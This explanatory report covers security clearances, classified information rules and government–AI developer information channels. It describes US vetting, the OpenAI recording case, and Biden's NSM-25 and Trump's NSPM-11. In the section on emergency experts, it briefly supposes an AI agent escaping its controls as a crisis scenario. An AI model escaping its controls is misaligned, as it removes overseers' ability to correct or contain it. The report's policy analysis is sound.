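# Security clearances and classified information channels between governments and AI developers

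## What are security clearances and classified channels?

A security clearance is a government's formal finding that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Information is classified when officials mark it as secret because its release could harm national security. Soldiers, diplomats and intelligence officers hold clearances, and so do many employees of private firms that build weapons, run secret computer systems or analyse intelligence. A firm needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, before it can hold classified material or contracts.

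Companies that build artificial intelligence now belong to this world too. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI train frontier models, which are AI models at or near the most capable level that exists at the time. A classified channel is any arrangement by which a government and a developer exchange classified information, in either direction. The best-documented channels are American, and they run on rules that officials wrote long before anyone trained a large language model. (Since late September 2026 US officials have written "super intelligence" in official texts where they used to write "AI".)

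### Who may classify information, and on what ground

Executive orders govern the American classification system almost exclusively, with nuclear weapons information as the most notable exception, according to Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026). The main order is Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009. Its text is available as the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009).

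Under that order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have "original classification authority", which belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads the President designates, and officials to whom they delegate it in writing. The information must belong to the US government, be under its control, or have been produced by or for it. It must also fall into one of eight categories, including military plans, intelligence sources and methods, weapons of mass destruction, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure, and scientific or technological matters that bear on national security. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause.

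The condition about ownership and control matters most for AI. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. When a developer trains a model with its own money on its own computers, the weights do not become classified under the order just because the model is powerful or dangerous. But the questions that a government weapons laboratory writes to test the model can be classified from the start, and so can the laboratory's report on the answers. If a contractor or grantee produces something that it believes needs classifying, it must protect the material and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

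The order also bars officials from classifying information to hide a violation of law, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. If they have significant doubt about whether to classify something, they are supposed to leave it unclassified, but that rule creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Information normally stays classified for ten years, though the official can set a shorter period or, for more sensitive material, a longer one of up to 25 years.

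Most classified documents are created without a new decision to classify anything. Anyone who summarises or paraphrases a secret must carry its markings into the new document, and needs no classification authority to do so. An engineer at an AI company who writes up notes from a secret briefing therefore creates another secret document. Harper gives the last government-wide counts, for 2017, as 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones (copies and paraphrases), a ratio of more than 800 to one. The oversight office then stopped publishing these totals because the agencies' data were so poor, so nobody outside government can say how much has been added since, on AI or anything else.

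### Levels, compartments and need-to-know

The order sets three classification levels according to the harm that officials expect from a leak. A leak of Confidential information could cause damage to national security, a leak of Secret information could cause serious damage, and a leak of Top Secret information could cause exceptionally grave damage.

To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance at the right level (a favourable finding of eligibility), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know. Need-to-know is a decision by the executive branch, not the person's employer, that the person requires the information to perform or assist a lawful government function. So a researcher with a Secret clearance cannot browse the government's secret files on AI, or tell an uncleared chief executive the classified information an agency has shared.

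Some material carries further restrictions. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) concerns or derives from intelligence sources, methods or analytical processes, according to the *SCIF Briefing* (2020), and people may handle it only within formal access control systems. Special access programs similarly protect other exceptionally vulnerable secrets. Only a few senior officials may create one, and they must keep the number of people with access reasonably small. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* notes that the owner of such information may impose extra conditions on people who already hold a clearance, such as passing a polygraph test or having no foreign-born relatives. The AI industry recruits scientists from all over the world, so a condition about relatives could exclude many of them.

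### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets a separate rule for nuclear weapons information. Its category of Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, unless officials have declassified the data or moved it to another category. Under federal regulations (eCFR), new information that fits this definition counts as classified until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification rules on it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because nobody has to mark it as classified first.

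Under the same rules in the eCFR, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may also declare privately generated information to be Restricted Data. The official must do so personally and in writing, and the department must then publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. Ordinary classification does not extend to privately generated information. Under the regulations' presumptions, officials generally treat mathematics, physics, engineering and other basic science as open, and detailed designs of nuclear explosives as secret.

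The rules apply to any person who generates information that might be Restricted Data, so an AI developer's staff could in principle create some by getting a model to produce real weapon-design details. They would also struggle to tell whether the model's answer was accurate, because the correct information is secret. Whether Congress should write a similar rule for AI research itself is a separate dispute.

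The Energy Department calls its clearances access authorizations. An L authorization corresponds to the investigation that other agencies carry out for Confidential and Secret clearances, and a Q authorization to the one for Top Secret. However, the department regards Restricted Data as more sensitive than other information classified at the same level, so a person needs a Q to see Secret Restricted Data. Someone with a Secret clearance from another agency could therefore read a Secret report on foreign hackers but not a Secret report on warhead design.

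### Secure rooms and isolated networks

Classification also governs where people may work. The ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) requires people to process, store, use or discuss all sensitive compartmented information (SCI) in an accredited facility, known as a SCIF (pronounced "skiff"). A SCIF may be a single room or a whole building. The head of an intelligence agency, or an official to whom the head delegates the power, must accredit it before anyone uses it. According to a Defense Department standard on the EverySpec site, Secret and Top Secret material outside the compartments does not necessarily require a SCIF.

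Computers that handle classified information also need to be kept separate. Electronic Design's *Air-Gapped Networks (Part 1)* defines an air-gapped network as one with no physical connection to any unsecured network, including the public internet. The US government runs SIPRNet for Secret material and JWICS for Top Secret. The Dispatch reported that officials could traditionally send top secret communications only from desktop computers on physically separate cables inside secure facilities, though several programs now aim to loosen that restriction. For cloud computing, the military uses numbered "impact levels". Impact Level 6 covers networks that handle secret data, and Breaking Defense (2026) describes Impact Level 7 as a semi-official tier.

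The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In June 2026, President Trump put its director in charge of the committee that sets security requirements for all national security systems (Hernandez, 2026, *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems*).

Most customers use frontier models over the internet, on machines run by the developer or its cloud partner. A fully isolated network has no internet connection, so someone must install a copy of the model inside it, and the developer then has no ordinary way to see what users ask.

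### The United Kingdom

Britain grades its information as Official, Secret or Top Secret. Security Check clearance allows regular access to Secret material and occasional, supervised access to Top Secret. Developed Vetting is for people who need frequent, unsupervised access to Top Secret, and involves a much more thorough investigation, including a long personal interview. The need-to-know principle applies in Britain too.

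### Four flows between governments and developers

Classified information, or material that is about to enter a classified setting, passes between the two sides in four main ways.

An agency finds certain employees of a developer eligible for access to classified information, then briefs them on secrets that bear on their work. In return, the employees can share technical knowledge that the agency lacks, but neither side may repeat the conversation to uncleared colleagues.

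In a classified evaluation, a developer gives an agency access to a model, sometimes before release, and government experts test it with classified questions, expertise or facilities. The agency decides how much of the results to share with the developer. President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directed agencies to build a lasting capacity for voluntary classified testing and gave the assessment of nuclear risk to the Energy Department. President Trump has since replaced that memorandum. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 sets up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and has the NSA decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

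Intelligence and law enforcement agencies give AI developers threat intelligence about who is trying to spy on them or steal from them, and how. In the 2024 memorandum, Biden named methods that foreign states had used against American science, including research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced hacking, and promised "appropriate Government assistance" to organisations outside government. These warnings are often classified at first, so the agency must either find someone at the company with a clearance or write a version it can release openly. Under an exception in Executive Order 13526, an agency head may disclose classified information to people without clearances to meet an imminent threat to life or defend the homeland, but must keep both the amount of information and the number of recipients as small as possible.

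The remaining flow is commercial. A developer supplies a model to a military or intelligence customer, which runs it on classified networks and feeds it classified material. In May 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with eight companies (SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle) to put AI on its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks. A department spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some were already on contract while others were still settling the details. In such deals, the customer's use of the model is usually secret even if the model itself is not.

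### Why governments depend on developers for information

The US government built or funded many of its strategic technologies, and so knew more about them than anyone else. In the 2024 memorandum, Biden credited national security institutions with pioneering radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion. By contrast, he noted, the shift to today's AI had happened mostly outside government, and much of the computing power and the scientific and engineering expertise behind it were concentrated in the private sector.

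This leaves a government short of both information and expertise. Without the weights, its testers can study a model only through whatever access the developer provides. The developer also holds the training records, which show what data and computing power went into a model and what went wrong during training, and unreleased models, which are often the best evidence of where the technology is heading. Most of the people who could interpret this material work for the developers, so even a government that obtained it might struggle to understand it.

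Information dependence here means a government's reliance on developers' own accounts for what it knows about AI progress. It is a matter of degree, since officials can also test public models, read published research, hire people from the companies and collect intelligence on foreign developers. But they learn little from these sources about a model that an American company finished training last week.

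The classification system does little about this on its own, because it lets the government control access to its own secrets but gives it no general power to obtain a company's. Trump's June 2026 order asks developers to work with the government on models still under development, but the framework is voluntary, and Lennett quotes language in it that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

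Classified channels could plausibly reduce governments' dependence on what developers tell them, deepen a closed relationship between the two, or do both. An agency that runs its own tests, with questions the developer has never seen, learns something it did not have to take on trust. But if the test, the result and the resulting advice are all classified, only the agency and the company know what was found, and each may want the other's goodwill. The effect could also depend on what kind of information is shared. Officials learn very little about how capable a company's next model will be from a warning about foreign hackers, but they might learn a good deal from a classified test of that model.

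## Who at AI companies can be cleared, and how?

Nobody in the United States can apply for a security clearance on their own. A government agency must first want the person to have access to classified information. Usually the agency either employs the person or gives classified work to a company with a facility clearance, which then puts forward the employees who will do the work. An AI developer therefore cannot have its research staff cleared as a precaution, because each person's clearance must be justified by work that requires access.

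Companies without a classified contract have a narrower route to clearances. The Department of Homeland Security sponsors clearances for selected people at firms that run critical infrastructure, such as power companies and banks, so that officials can warn them about threats. Someone cleared this way can attend a secret briefing on government premises, but the clearance does not allow their employer to keep classified documents.

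### From the questionnaire to the decision

When a developer wants to put an engineer on a classified contract, its security officer opens a clearance request and the engineer fills in a long questionnaire, traditionally Standard Form 86. It covers roughly ten years of homes and jobs, as well as foreign travel, relatives and contacts abroad, debts, drug use and trouble with the police. A deliberately false answer is a federal crime. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets most contractors' staff, checks the answers. For a Secret clearance, its investigators rely mostly on records, such as credit and criminal files. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant and people who know them.

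Officials called adjudicators make the decision, using thirteen guidelines from the Director of National Intelligence. The guidelines include allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, finances, alcohol, drugs, criminal conduct and past handling of protected information. Adjudicators consider the whole person rather than adding up a score, so a debt the applicant has paid off counts against them less than one they tried to hide. If real doubt remains, adjudicators must refuse the clearance. A contractor's employee who faces refusal receives written reasons and can contest them before an administrative judge.

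The guidelines on foreign influence and drug use are awkward for AI laboratories. A scientist with parents in Shanghai can expect long questions about foreign influence, even if the scientist is an American citizen. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, warned in a 2025 report that drug-use standards may disqualify or put off experts from places like Silicon Valley, where it says drug use is more common. It suggested that agencies consider a shorter period of past drug use, or grant more waivers to people who have important expertise and pose little risk.

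The institute also estimated that a Secret clearance takes several months, and that Top Secret with access to intelligence compartments takes from six months to more than a year. Official averages change from quarter to quarter. In a 2004 law, Congress asked agencies to decide 90 per cent of cases within an average of 60 days, as far as practical. An AI company may well release several new models before one of its engineers gets a decision on Top Secret clearance with compartment access, though agencies can grant an interim clearance while the investigation continues.

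Checks continue after a favourable decision. Officials used to reinvestigate cleared people every five or ten years. Under continuous vetting, automated systems now search criminal, financial and other records and alert officials to anything new. Cleared people must also report certain foreign travel and contacts. An engineer who leaves the job that required the clearance loses access, but for two years afterwards a new sponsor can usually restore their eligibility without starting again.

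### Clearing the company

A company cannot apply for a facility clearance alone either. An agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, on the grounds that the company needs classified information to bid for or carry out particular work. The company must be organized under US law, sign a security agreement with the government, and name the managers responsible for security. Four of them need clearances at the same level as the company's: the senior management official (usually the chief executive), the chair of the board, the security officer, and the official in charge of detecting insider threats. Other directors can stay uncleared if the board formally excludes them from access to classified information.

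A large company can keep its top executives out of the clearance process by putting classified work into a subsidiary. The subsidiary's managers get clearances, and the parent company formally gives up access to the classified information. Google, for instance, set up a subsidiary called Google Public Sector in 2022 to sell to government. The head of an AI lab may therefore not know what the company's cleared staff know, and may have signed an agreement to be excluded from that information.

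Officials then look at foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The company fills in a form that asks, among other things, whether any foreign person owns 5 per cent or more of a class of its shares, and whether it has foreign directors, debts, income or contracts. If the answers worry officials, the company has to reduce the risk before it can get or keep its clearance. For a small stake with no seat on the board, a board resolution that shuts the investor out of classified matters may be enough. A foreign owner with real control may have to accept outside directors who are cleared American citizens, or hand over its voting rights to such people.

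AI developers have raised money around the world, so this form matters to them. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* notes that Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, and that the two plan a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. The investment is probably too small a share of the merged company to reach 5 per cent, but the form also covers contracts with foreign partners. Neither the investment nor the data centre would bar the company from classified work, though officials could ask about both.

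### The citizenship rule

Only US citizens can hold an ordinary American clearance, so permanent residents are ineligible however long they have lived in the country. Dual citizens are eligible, though adjudicators may examine their foreign ties more closely.

The one narrow exception for non-citizens is a limited access authorization. An agency can grant one to someone with a rare skill that the government urgently needs and that no cleared citizen can supply. It covers specified information up to the Secret level and excludes Top Secret material, Restricted Data and intelligence compartments. A foreign researcher could in principle receive one to work on a particular Secret project, but not to take part in a classified evaluation of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon.

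Britain also requires a sponsor, but its vetting system gives more weight to residence. Applicants for Security Check clearance have normally lived in the United Kingdom for five years, and applicants for Developed Vetting for ten. Some posts also have nationality rules. A foreign researcher who has worked for years at Google DeepMind in London may therefore be easier to clear in Britain than a similar colleague in California would be in the United States.

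No AI company has published what share of its staff the American rule excludes, and the best available figure covers the field as a whole. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, that roughly 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. This figure overstates the share who cannot get a clearance, because it counts people who have since become citizens and Americans who studied abroad.

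Visa data give a lower and less complete count. Anthropic had 219 people approved for H-1B visas, the main temporary visa for skilled workers, between fiscal years 2021 and 2026, according to Rahman (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas* notes that these approvals span several years and may not match the current workforce. The count also excludes green card holders and people on other visas.

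American law limits a developer's ability to simplify clearances by hiring only citizens. Employers generally may not discriminate by citizenship status unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A company can therefore require citizenship for a job on a classified contract, but it has much less freedom to do so for the researchers who train its models. The rule also protects US citizens, and in August 2026 OpenAI agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle Justice Department claims that it had favoured temporary visa holders over US workers, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to pay $3.2M to settle DOJ worker discrimination case* (2026).

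Most of those researchers never need a clearance. A frontier model's weights are not classified, so a foreign national can lawfully work on them without a government background check. But if the government thinks the model is dangerous, that person may be unable to find out why.

### The OpenAI recording case

In October 2026, that gap became a criminal matter. On 30 September, staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that, according to the criminal complaint, footage placed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer, near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it. A camera the company then installed in the room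 allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. OpenAI called in the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October (one report says the 8th). The company also fired him, and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

Alfozan is a Saudi citizen with an American green card, so he could not have held an ordinary clearance. He is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. The Straits Times noted that the complaint does not accuse him of spying, but prosecutors have since said he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They also claim to have found hundreds of audio files on his computer. Dozens were recorded at OpenAI in September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated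 with the Saudi government*, and many involved what prosecutors say "may be trade secrets".

He denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia and has pleaded not guilty. A judge first held him without bail, then released him on a $1 million bond in November, as The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reported. Prosecutors asked the court on 25 November to return him to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) gave 3 December as the hearing date. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026).

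People have used the case to argue for two different measures. The researchers in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) want tighter control of what any employee can access. Others want closer scrutiny of foreign staff. Mint's *AI national security threat* presented the arrest alongside remarks by Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, who called weak oversight of foreign nationals at AI companies a national security threat.

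The known facts support the first argument better. The engineer allegedly entered a room he had no reason to be in, and the room had no camera. A lock and a camera would have helped regardless of his nationality. If the claims about his Saudi contacts are true, a government-style investigation might have found them, since it covers foreign contacts, but only if he had them when he joined or if the checks continued afterward. Citizenship is also a poor guide to who will secretly work for a foreign government. Ahmad Abouammo, the former Twitter employee convicted in 2022 of acting for Saudi Arabia, was an American citizen. One untried case doesn't show how common the problem is, and other companies may have found similar devices without disclosing it.

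### Vetting without a clearance

The government can help AI companies vet their staff without granting clearances. NSPM-11, President Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. The memorandum lists "assisting with personnel vetting" among the possible forms of help, as quoted by Just Security. A week later the Commerce Department temporarily restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Officials had also floated barring foreign employees from frontier models altogether, and reportedly dropped the idea after companies objected.

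A Just Security article proposes a middle course between a ban and no checks, in which companies would scale the checks to the harm a person could do. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names compared with government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test models for weapons knowledge would answer questions about travel, business ties and contacts abroad. The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something closer to a clearance investigation, followed by continuous vetting.

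The argument is based as much on export law as on the risk of spying. If a foreign employee in California gets controlled technical information from an internal model, the law can treat this as an export to the employee's home country. Defence and semiconductor firms have handled the same rule for decades with written plans for who may see what. This is harder for AI companies because a model can produce controlled information on demand, so logging which files people open is not enough. Just Security recommends that the companies log what people ask internal models and what the models answer.

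State law makes deeper checks harder. In California, an employer that hires an outside investigator must tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. These rules make sense in ordinary hiring, but a company that suspects a candidate of working for a foreign service would not want to share its findings. Under NSPM-11, an agency could keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation. This would spare companies the legal problem, but neither the company nor a rejected candidate could examine the recommendation. Someone refused a clearance gets reasons and a hearing. A workable scheme would need something similar, but I don't expect companies to ask for it.

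### Who is known to hold a clearance

No agency or developer has published a count of cleared staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. The evidence consists of company statements and job advertisements, which show that cleared staff exist but give little information about how many there are or what they have seen.

OpenAI has said the most about its cleared staff. In January 2025, when it announced that its models would run at Los Alamos National Laboratory, it said that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would consult on safety. It has since described cleared engineers as part of its work for the Pentagon. All four companies have advertised jobs that require or prefer an active clearance, mostly in engineering and sales for government customers. Such advertisements usually mean that the company wants to avoid the wait for a new clearance. xAI is a special case because it now belongs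 to SpaceX, which launches secret satellites and has employed cleared people for years.

Among chief executives of AI companies, Elon Musk has the best-documented clearance. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that he held a Top Secret clearance, and that SpaceX's lawyers had advised against seeking higher access for him because it would bring questions about his drug use and foreign contacts. Clearances are not public records, so claims about other chief executives generally depend on what they or unnamed officials have told reporters. An invitation to a secret briefing is weak evidence of a clearance, because officials can arrange access for a single meeting.

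### What a cleared employee may say

A cleared employee signs a nondisclosure agreement that lasts for life unless the government releases them from it. If a developer's security lead learns in a Secret briefing that foreign hackers have compromised a software tool the company's researchers use every day, she may not warn the researchers, even in her own words, or say in an email that the tool is compromised. If a newspaper prints the story, she still cannot confirm it.

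Her best option is to ask the agency for a version she can pass on. Intelligence reports sometimes include one, below a line that separates it from the secret part. This version might name the tool and the fix but leave out how anyone found out. She can also use her ordinary powers at the company, such as by removing the tool from every machine, provided the agency agrees that this won't alert the hackers. The company's logs still belong to the company, so if she finds signs of a break-in there, her team can generally work on them openly, though she has to be careful that the search doesn't reveal the tip.

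The researchers lose a tool they like without being told why. Some will comply, and some will reinstall it at home. They cannot judge whether the threat justifies the disruption, and she cannot correct them when they guess wrong. The problem would be worse if the warning concerned the model itself, such as a dangerous ability that government testers had found, because she might not be able to tell the people best placed to fix the model.

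### Emergencies and outside experts

An agency can move faster in a crisis by giving someone temporary access while the investigation is under way, or by reading a person in for one meeting. The emergency exception in Executive Order 13526 is worded broadly enough to cover foreign nationals too, but it would suit an attack in progress better than a slow debate over whether a new model is safe.

The Institute for Law & AI concluded that the existing system would be too slow if the government needed outside AI experts within days, for instance after thieves took a model's weights or an AI agent escaped its controls. Even the faster hiring routes often take three to six months. One of them lets agencies borrow staff from universities and other organisations and share the cost, but it excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is. Experts hired as consultants may not do work that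 regular employees already do.

Financial conflicts of interest are another barrier. AI researchers often hold shares or options in their employers, and federal rules may require them to sell or to stay out of decisions that affect the company. Few would give up their equity for a few weeks of public service, and some restrictions continue after they leave government. Employers may also refuse to lend their experts in a crisis, when they are likely to need the same people themselves.

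The institute's most ambitious proposal was a national reserve corps of AI experts whom the government would vet and clear in advance. Members would train together, serve for short periods as temporary government employees, and get pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. NSPM-11 also includes plans for a reserve of outside AI talent. A reserve would avoid the wait for clearances during a crisis if an agency kept sponsoring its members between crises. It would still draw mainly on citizens, and a member from OpenAI or Anthropic might have to sit out a crisis involving their own company's model.

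## What did the 2024 memorandum promise, and what replaced it?

A clearance allows a person to receive secrets but does not oblige any agency to share them. For AI, the instructions to share came in President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) of 24 October 2024. A presidential memorandum binds executive branch officials but gives companies and citizens no rights they can enforce in court, and NSM-25 placed no duties on developers. A later president can cancel such a memorandum with a signature, and President Trump did so on 5 June 2026, when he replaced NSM-25 with NSPM-11.

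Biden attached a classified annex to the memorandum, so the public text may not contain every instruction he gave, but it is fairly specific about who should inform whom, and by when.

### One office for developers to deal with

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that sets technical standards. Biden made it the government's main contact for developers on voluntary testing before and after a model's release. It was also to lead the unclassified tests. These would cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act on their own, and could include privacy, discrimination and free expression.

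Biden's memorandum kept AISI out of decisions about whether the military or intelligence agencies should use a model, and left those decisions to the agencies that wanted to use it. Because AISI looked for dangers in models but was not a buyer, a developer could in principle tell it about a weakness without telling a customer, though AISI could pass what it learned to other agencies.

Within 180 days, by 22 April 2025, AISI was to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The testers would check whether a model could help with hacking, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts by itself, or automate the building of other models with those abilities. AISI then had to report the risks it found, and any fixes to make before release, to the President's national security adviser, the developer and,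 where appropriate, other agencies.

Biden's memorandum also said that if any agency decided that someone could use a model to significantly harm public safety, the government would send the finding, and any recommended fix, to the developer through AISI. The rule set no deadline for this and gave AISI no power to make the company act.

### Classified tests and the route back to the company

The NSA had 120 days, until 21 February 2025, to develop rapid classified testing of how much a model could help with cyberattacks. The Energy Department, acting mainly through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), had the same deadline for testing nuclear and radiological risks. Biden's wording was softer for the department, which "shall seek to develop" its capability, than for the NSA, which "shall develop" one. The department also had to set up the legal and technical means of moving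 a company's model into its facilities.

From April 2025, the department was to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of the NNSA receiving a model at the right classification level. Time spent negotiating access did not count toward the 30 days, so if a developer negotiated for three months, officials could have waited four months for an answer without the department missing its deadline.

Agencies had until 22 May 2025 to agree on a plan for classified tests concerning chemical and biological weapons, including safeguards so that nobody mistook the tests for weapons research. The Energy Department was to open a pilot testing project by 21 July. The department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), published the day after Biden signed the memorandum, lists these duties and describes the department as a coordinator of chemical and biological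 assessments across the government.

Any agency that ran or paid for a safety test had to send the results to AISI within 30 days of finishing, as far as secrecy rules allowed. Those rules could greatly limit sharing, because AISI staff needed clearances to read a classified report, and a nuclear report containing Restricted Data could require a Q clearance from the Energy Department.

The published text also did not direct the NSA or the NNSA to report the results of classified tests to the model's developer. A company could try to negotiate for those results before handing over a model. Otherwise, it could count on hearing, through AISI, only about a danger serious enough to threaten public safety.

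The table sets out the main flows in the published text.

| Direction | What was to move | Deadline | Force of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to government | Access to frontier models for AISI's tests | At least two models by 22 April 2025 | Voluntary for developers |
| Developer to government | Models for classified tests by the NSA and NNSA | Testing capability by 21 February 2025 | Voluntary for developers |
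| Government to developer | AISI's feedback on risks and fixes | No separate date | Required of AISI |
| Government to developer | Findings of significant danger to the public | None | AISI named as the channel |
| Government to developer | Guidance on testing models and managing risks | 22 April 2025 | Required of AISI |
| Agency to agency | Results of safety tests, sent to AISI | 30 days after each test | Required, within secrecy rules |
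| Agency to agency | Warnings about risks in a contractor's AI system, shared among military and intelligence agencies | None | Agencies to develop a policy |
| Agency to President | AISI's summary of its findings and the fixes | 21 July 2025, then yearly | Required |
| Agency to President | The Energy Department's nuclear and radiological assessment | 21 July 2025, then yearly | Required |
| Agency to President | Departments' accounts of their work under the memorandum | 21 July 2025, then yearly for at least five years | Required |

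### How far was it two-way?

AISI's unclassified tests come closest to the two-way information sharing that commentators often say this system provides. A developer lends a model and gets back an account of what the testers found. The rest of the system fits that description much less well.

Besides test results, the government's main asset was its knowledge of foreign spying. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) said the memorandum directed agencies to give developers "timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information". The published memorandum has no such clause. It contains Biden's general promise of assistance, an order to review intelligence priorities so that agencies would identify more threats to the AI industry, and an order to list weak points in the AI supply chain and reduce the risks. Agencies could have done all of this without briefing any company. The closest clause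 directed several agencies to publish unclassified guidance on known AI vulnerabilities and threats, where appropriate.

The missing instruction may be in the classified annex, or the officials who wrote the fact sheet may have overstated the general promise. Either way, a developer that got no warnings could not cite a public clause when asking why.

Everything in the memorandum was optional for developers, who could refuse a test or offer one model and hold back a more capable one. The memorandum contained no request for training records, computing budgets or forecasts of what the next model would do.

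That gap mattered less in October 2024, because a compulsory scheme existed beside the voluntary one. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, Biden had used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to make developers of the largest models report their training plans, their protection of model weights and their safety test results. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, so the voluntary system in NSM-25 had to work without the compulsory reports that had accompanied it.

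The main reports went to the President through his national security adviser, and Biden did not order any agency to send a copy to Congress or a court. Congressional committees could still request a report, but they would first have to know that it existed and was worth requesting. Biden required the government to publish its framework for agencies' own use of AI, and he named the public's limited access to information about that use as a risk. He made no similar provision for what agencies learned about companies' models.

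### Which deadlines did agencies meet?

Only two sets of tasks fell due while Biden was still President, and both concerned committees inside the government. Those concerning a working group on buying AI were due by 23 November 2024, and those concerning a group of agencies' chief AI officers by 8 December.

AISI, however, had already started testing. In November 2024 it and its British counterpart published the results of a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published results for OpenAI's o1. They tested both models' abilities in hacking, biology and software development. On paper, this met Biden's request to test two models, four months before the deadline.

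The memorandum was only partly responsible for the testing. Anthropic released its model two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so the testing before release was already over. AISI got access to both companies' models through agreements it signed with them in August. The results were also made public, which Biden had not required.

AISI also set up a task force in November 2024 with the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Homeland Security Department and the National Institutes of Health to coordinate tests of models for national security risks. In January 2025 it published a second draft of its guidance on preventing the misuse of models. This covered part of the guidance due in April, but was not yet in final form.

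Trump's arrival put the rest in doubt. On 23 January 2025 he ordered officials to review everything the government had done under Executive Order 14110, including NSM-25, which Biden had written to carry out an instruction in the executive order. Trump did not formally cancel NSM-25 for another sixteen months, and most of its deadlines passed in that time.

The civilian part of the system survived in altered form. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name but keeping the office as the industry's main contact for testing and the leader of unclassified evaluations. By July 2025 CAISI's role no longer depended on Biden's memorandum, and Trump's AI Action Plan that month also gave it a leading part in evaluating frontier models for national security risks.

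Outsiders have a harder time judging the classified part, because Biden did not require the NSA or the NNSA to announce that their testing was ready or to publish the reports due in July 2025. The NNSA had begun testing an Anthropic model in a classified setting before Biden signed the memorandum, but that one test doesn't prove that the agency could examine any new model within 30 days, the standard Biden set.

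### What Trump removed

In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump's officials justified cancelling NSM-25 by calling it outdated and saying it had burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single vendors. These complaints were about how agencies buy and use AI, and the officials raised none about testing companies' models or reporting the results. But Trump cancelled the whole memorandum and its associated guidance, including the information-sharing clauses.

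Early commentary also focused on use. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift in priority from governance to fast adoption. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* treated NSPM-11 as part of a wider agenda that included rolling back Biden-era oversight requirements. Both descriptions are fair, but they leave out a change in who deals with developers and about what. Biden had asked a civilian office to find out what a model could do in the wrong hands, while Trump asked security agencies to help keep models from falling into them.

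The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives no task to the Commerce Department or CAISI. The Secretary of Commerce is also not among the fifteen officials it addresses, though that alone would prove little, since the NSA Director is missing from the list too and still receives several tasks. Trump also did not renew the orders to test models for nuclear, chemical and biological risks, to send test results to CAISI within 30 days, or to give the President a yearly summary of the testers' findings.

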